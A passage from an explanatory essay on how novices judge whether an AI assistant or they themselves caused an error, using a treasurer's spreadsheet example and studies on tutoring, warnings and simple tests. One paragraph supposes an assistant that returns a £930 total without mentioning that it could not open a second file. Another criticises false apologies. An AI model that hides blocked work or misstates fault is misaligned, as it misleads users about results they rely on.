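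Some participants saw only the correct equation after each attempt, while others also got either a general explanation or one about their particular error. A fourth group talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. This group corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that got explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than the correct equation alone.

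The assistant could therefore ask the treasurer what is different about the amount in row 31, and let him notice the word "pounds". He would learn that the mistake was his and that he could fix it. Asher and colleagues suggest that learners may see errors they never resolve as evidence of low ability, but can gain confidence from errors they overcome.

The tutor in this experiment had the correct answer to every problem, so it could detect the learner's errors. An assistant that asks guiding questions about its own faulty formula could lead a novice to look for a mistake they never made. People who only want a total may also have no patience for questions.

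### Shorter answers and constant doubt

All of these replies come after a complaint, so they don't help with errors that nobody notices. Changes to the original answer could help earlier. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two such changes with people learning a technical subject. They shortened one chatbot's replies and had another chatbot express uncertainty in every reply.

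Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. A wrong step may be easier to find when less text surrounds it. But the treasurer's formula was already short, and he still couldn't read it. Shortening a reply could even hide an error if it removed a sentence such as "This adds up rows 2 to 50", which he could have checked against his list without understanding formulas.

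Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep people engaged in learning when they use the chatbot less. Constant doubt, like constant apology, doesn't show which answers are wrong, so users can only trust every answer a little less and end up rejecting some correct ones too.

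"I assumed that your list ends at row 50" would be more useful, because the treasurer would know which part of the answer to doubt and that the assistant chose the number. If the total were still wrong, he would have less reason to blame how he phrased his request.

Like the earlier study with planted errors, this was a quasi-experiment, and its main results concern errors and learning rather than blame.

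### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant that followed this advice might have asked the treasurer how long his list was.

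A separate passage covers "execution errors", in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. Its measures include avoiding mistakes of fact and reasoning, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. These are mostly ways to prevent errors and limit their harm, rather than guidance on what to tell a user afterwards. But the last one supports the third reply over the second, because the treasurer can't decide what to check if he doesn't know which step failed.

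Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that the company wants its model Claude to be both helpful and honest, and to avoid deception. This counts against false apologies as well as denials. An assistant that takes the blame for "250 pounds" may sound considerate, but it misleads the treasurer about his spreadsheet.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may not always behave that way. OpenAI (2026) calls its own document a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*.

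An assistant can also mislead people by not mentioning that something blocked its work, and a novice may find this harder to discover than a wrong formula. Suppose the treasurer keeps his payments in two files and asks an assistant to add up the travel costs, but it can open only one. If it returns £930 without mentioning the other file, he has no faulty formula to show a friend, and every step he can see may be correct. He would probably check his own figures first, because he has no reason to think the assistant left anything out.

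### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Microsoft's design guidelines advise companies to help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes. Google's *Be accountable for errors* recommends planning for errors from the start, explaining the system so people know what to expect, and giving them a way to continue when it fails. Both are advice to designers rather than evidence that these measures work.

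General warnings have a poor record of helping people find errors. Baker and Anderson's readers noticed no more inconsistencies when they knew that some passages contained them. Most of Zi and colleagues' students assumed at least once that faulty code worked, despite a reminder about bugs. Tabatabaei and colleagues' participants knew that the robot might make minor errors, but after one puzzle without any, they still rated their trust in it at 6.66 out of 7. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, but the warned participants' trust was clearly still high enough for later errors to disappoint them.

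A warning might help people explain a failure more than it helps them notice one. The treasurer in the earlier calculation suspected the assistant too little because he believed it erred in 1% of tasks, when the rate was 15%. Since "AI can make mistakes" is true at both rates, correcting his estimate would take a more specific warning, such as "About one in seven formulas from this assistant is wrong." That would work even if he still couldn't read the formula. To give such a figure, a company would need to know the error rate for that kind of task and user. None of these studies tested whether giving one would change whom people blame.

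### Tests a novice can run

The treasurer can test the formula without understanding it. He could add £1,000 to one travel payment, see what happens to the total, and then restore the original amount.

| Payment he raises by £1,000 | New total | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One near the top of the list | £1,930 | The formula counts this payment |
| The last one, below row 50 | £930 | The formula leaves this payment out |
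| The one typed as "250 pounds", which he retypes as 1250 | £2,180 | The spreadsheet had been skipping this amount |

The first two rows apply to the original failure, and the third to the version in which he made the mistake. In the third, the total rises by £1,250 instead of £1,000 because the spreadsheet now also counts the original £250.

This test separates two causes that he couldn't otherwise tell apart, since both give £930. It also lets him check the assistant's explanation. If the assistant says the formula stops at row 50, he can change a payment below that row and see whether the result changes. "My formula was wrong" gives him nothing specific to try. The test can't show who should have prevented the error, but it would stop him from rewriting a request when the fault is in his data.

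Even when a test is available, a novice may need somebody to suggest it and explain what each result would mean. Pădurean and colleagues' students could see which tests their programs had failed, yet they concentrated on rewording their requests. The assistant could suggest and explain a test along with its answer, for example by advising the treasurer to change the last payment and check that the total changes too. Ren's reflection questions led students to accept wrong advice less often, and a simple test would give a novice better grounds for answering such questions.

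Tests can also give false reassurance. If the treasurer edited only the payment near the top, he would see the total change and might conclude the formula was correct. He would then have even more reason to think the missing £250 was his own fault.

### Practice with marked AI errors

Training can prepare people before they encounter an assistant's error themselves. Teachers could collect an assistant's wrong answers, mark the faulty steps, and explain them, as in the experiments on erroneous examples where beginners gained most from feedback. The treasurer's formula would make a good exercise, with the "50" highlighted beside a list that runs to row 64.

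The closest evidence comes from Fan and Chang, whose students caught somewhat more planted errors after practice in revising complete AI drafts. But these students had not studied marked errors, and they probably knew more than a complete beginner would.

Practice on one kind of error may not help with another. Someone who has studied formula ranges that stop too early will know to check the last row, but may not suspect an amount that the spreadsheet treats as text. Learners also know that the mistakes in these exercises are the AI's, so they get no practice in deciding whose mistake it was. A more realistic exercise would mix the assistant's errors with learners' own and ask them to find the cause before anyone points it out.
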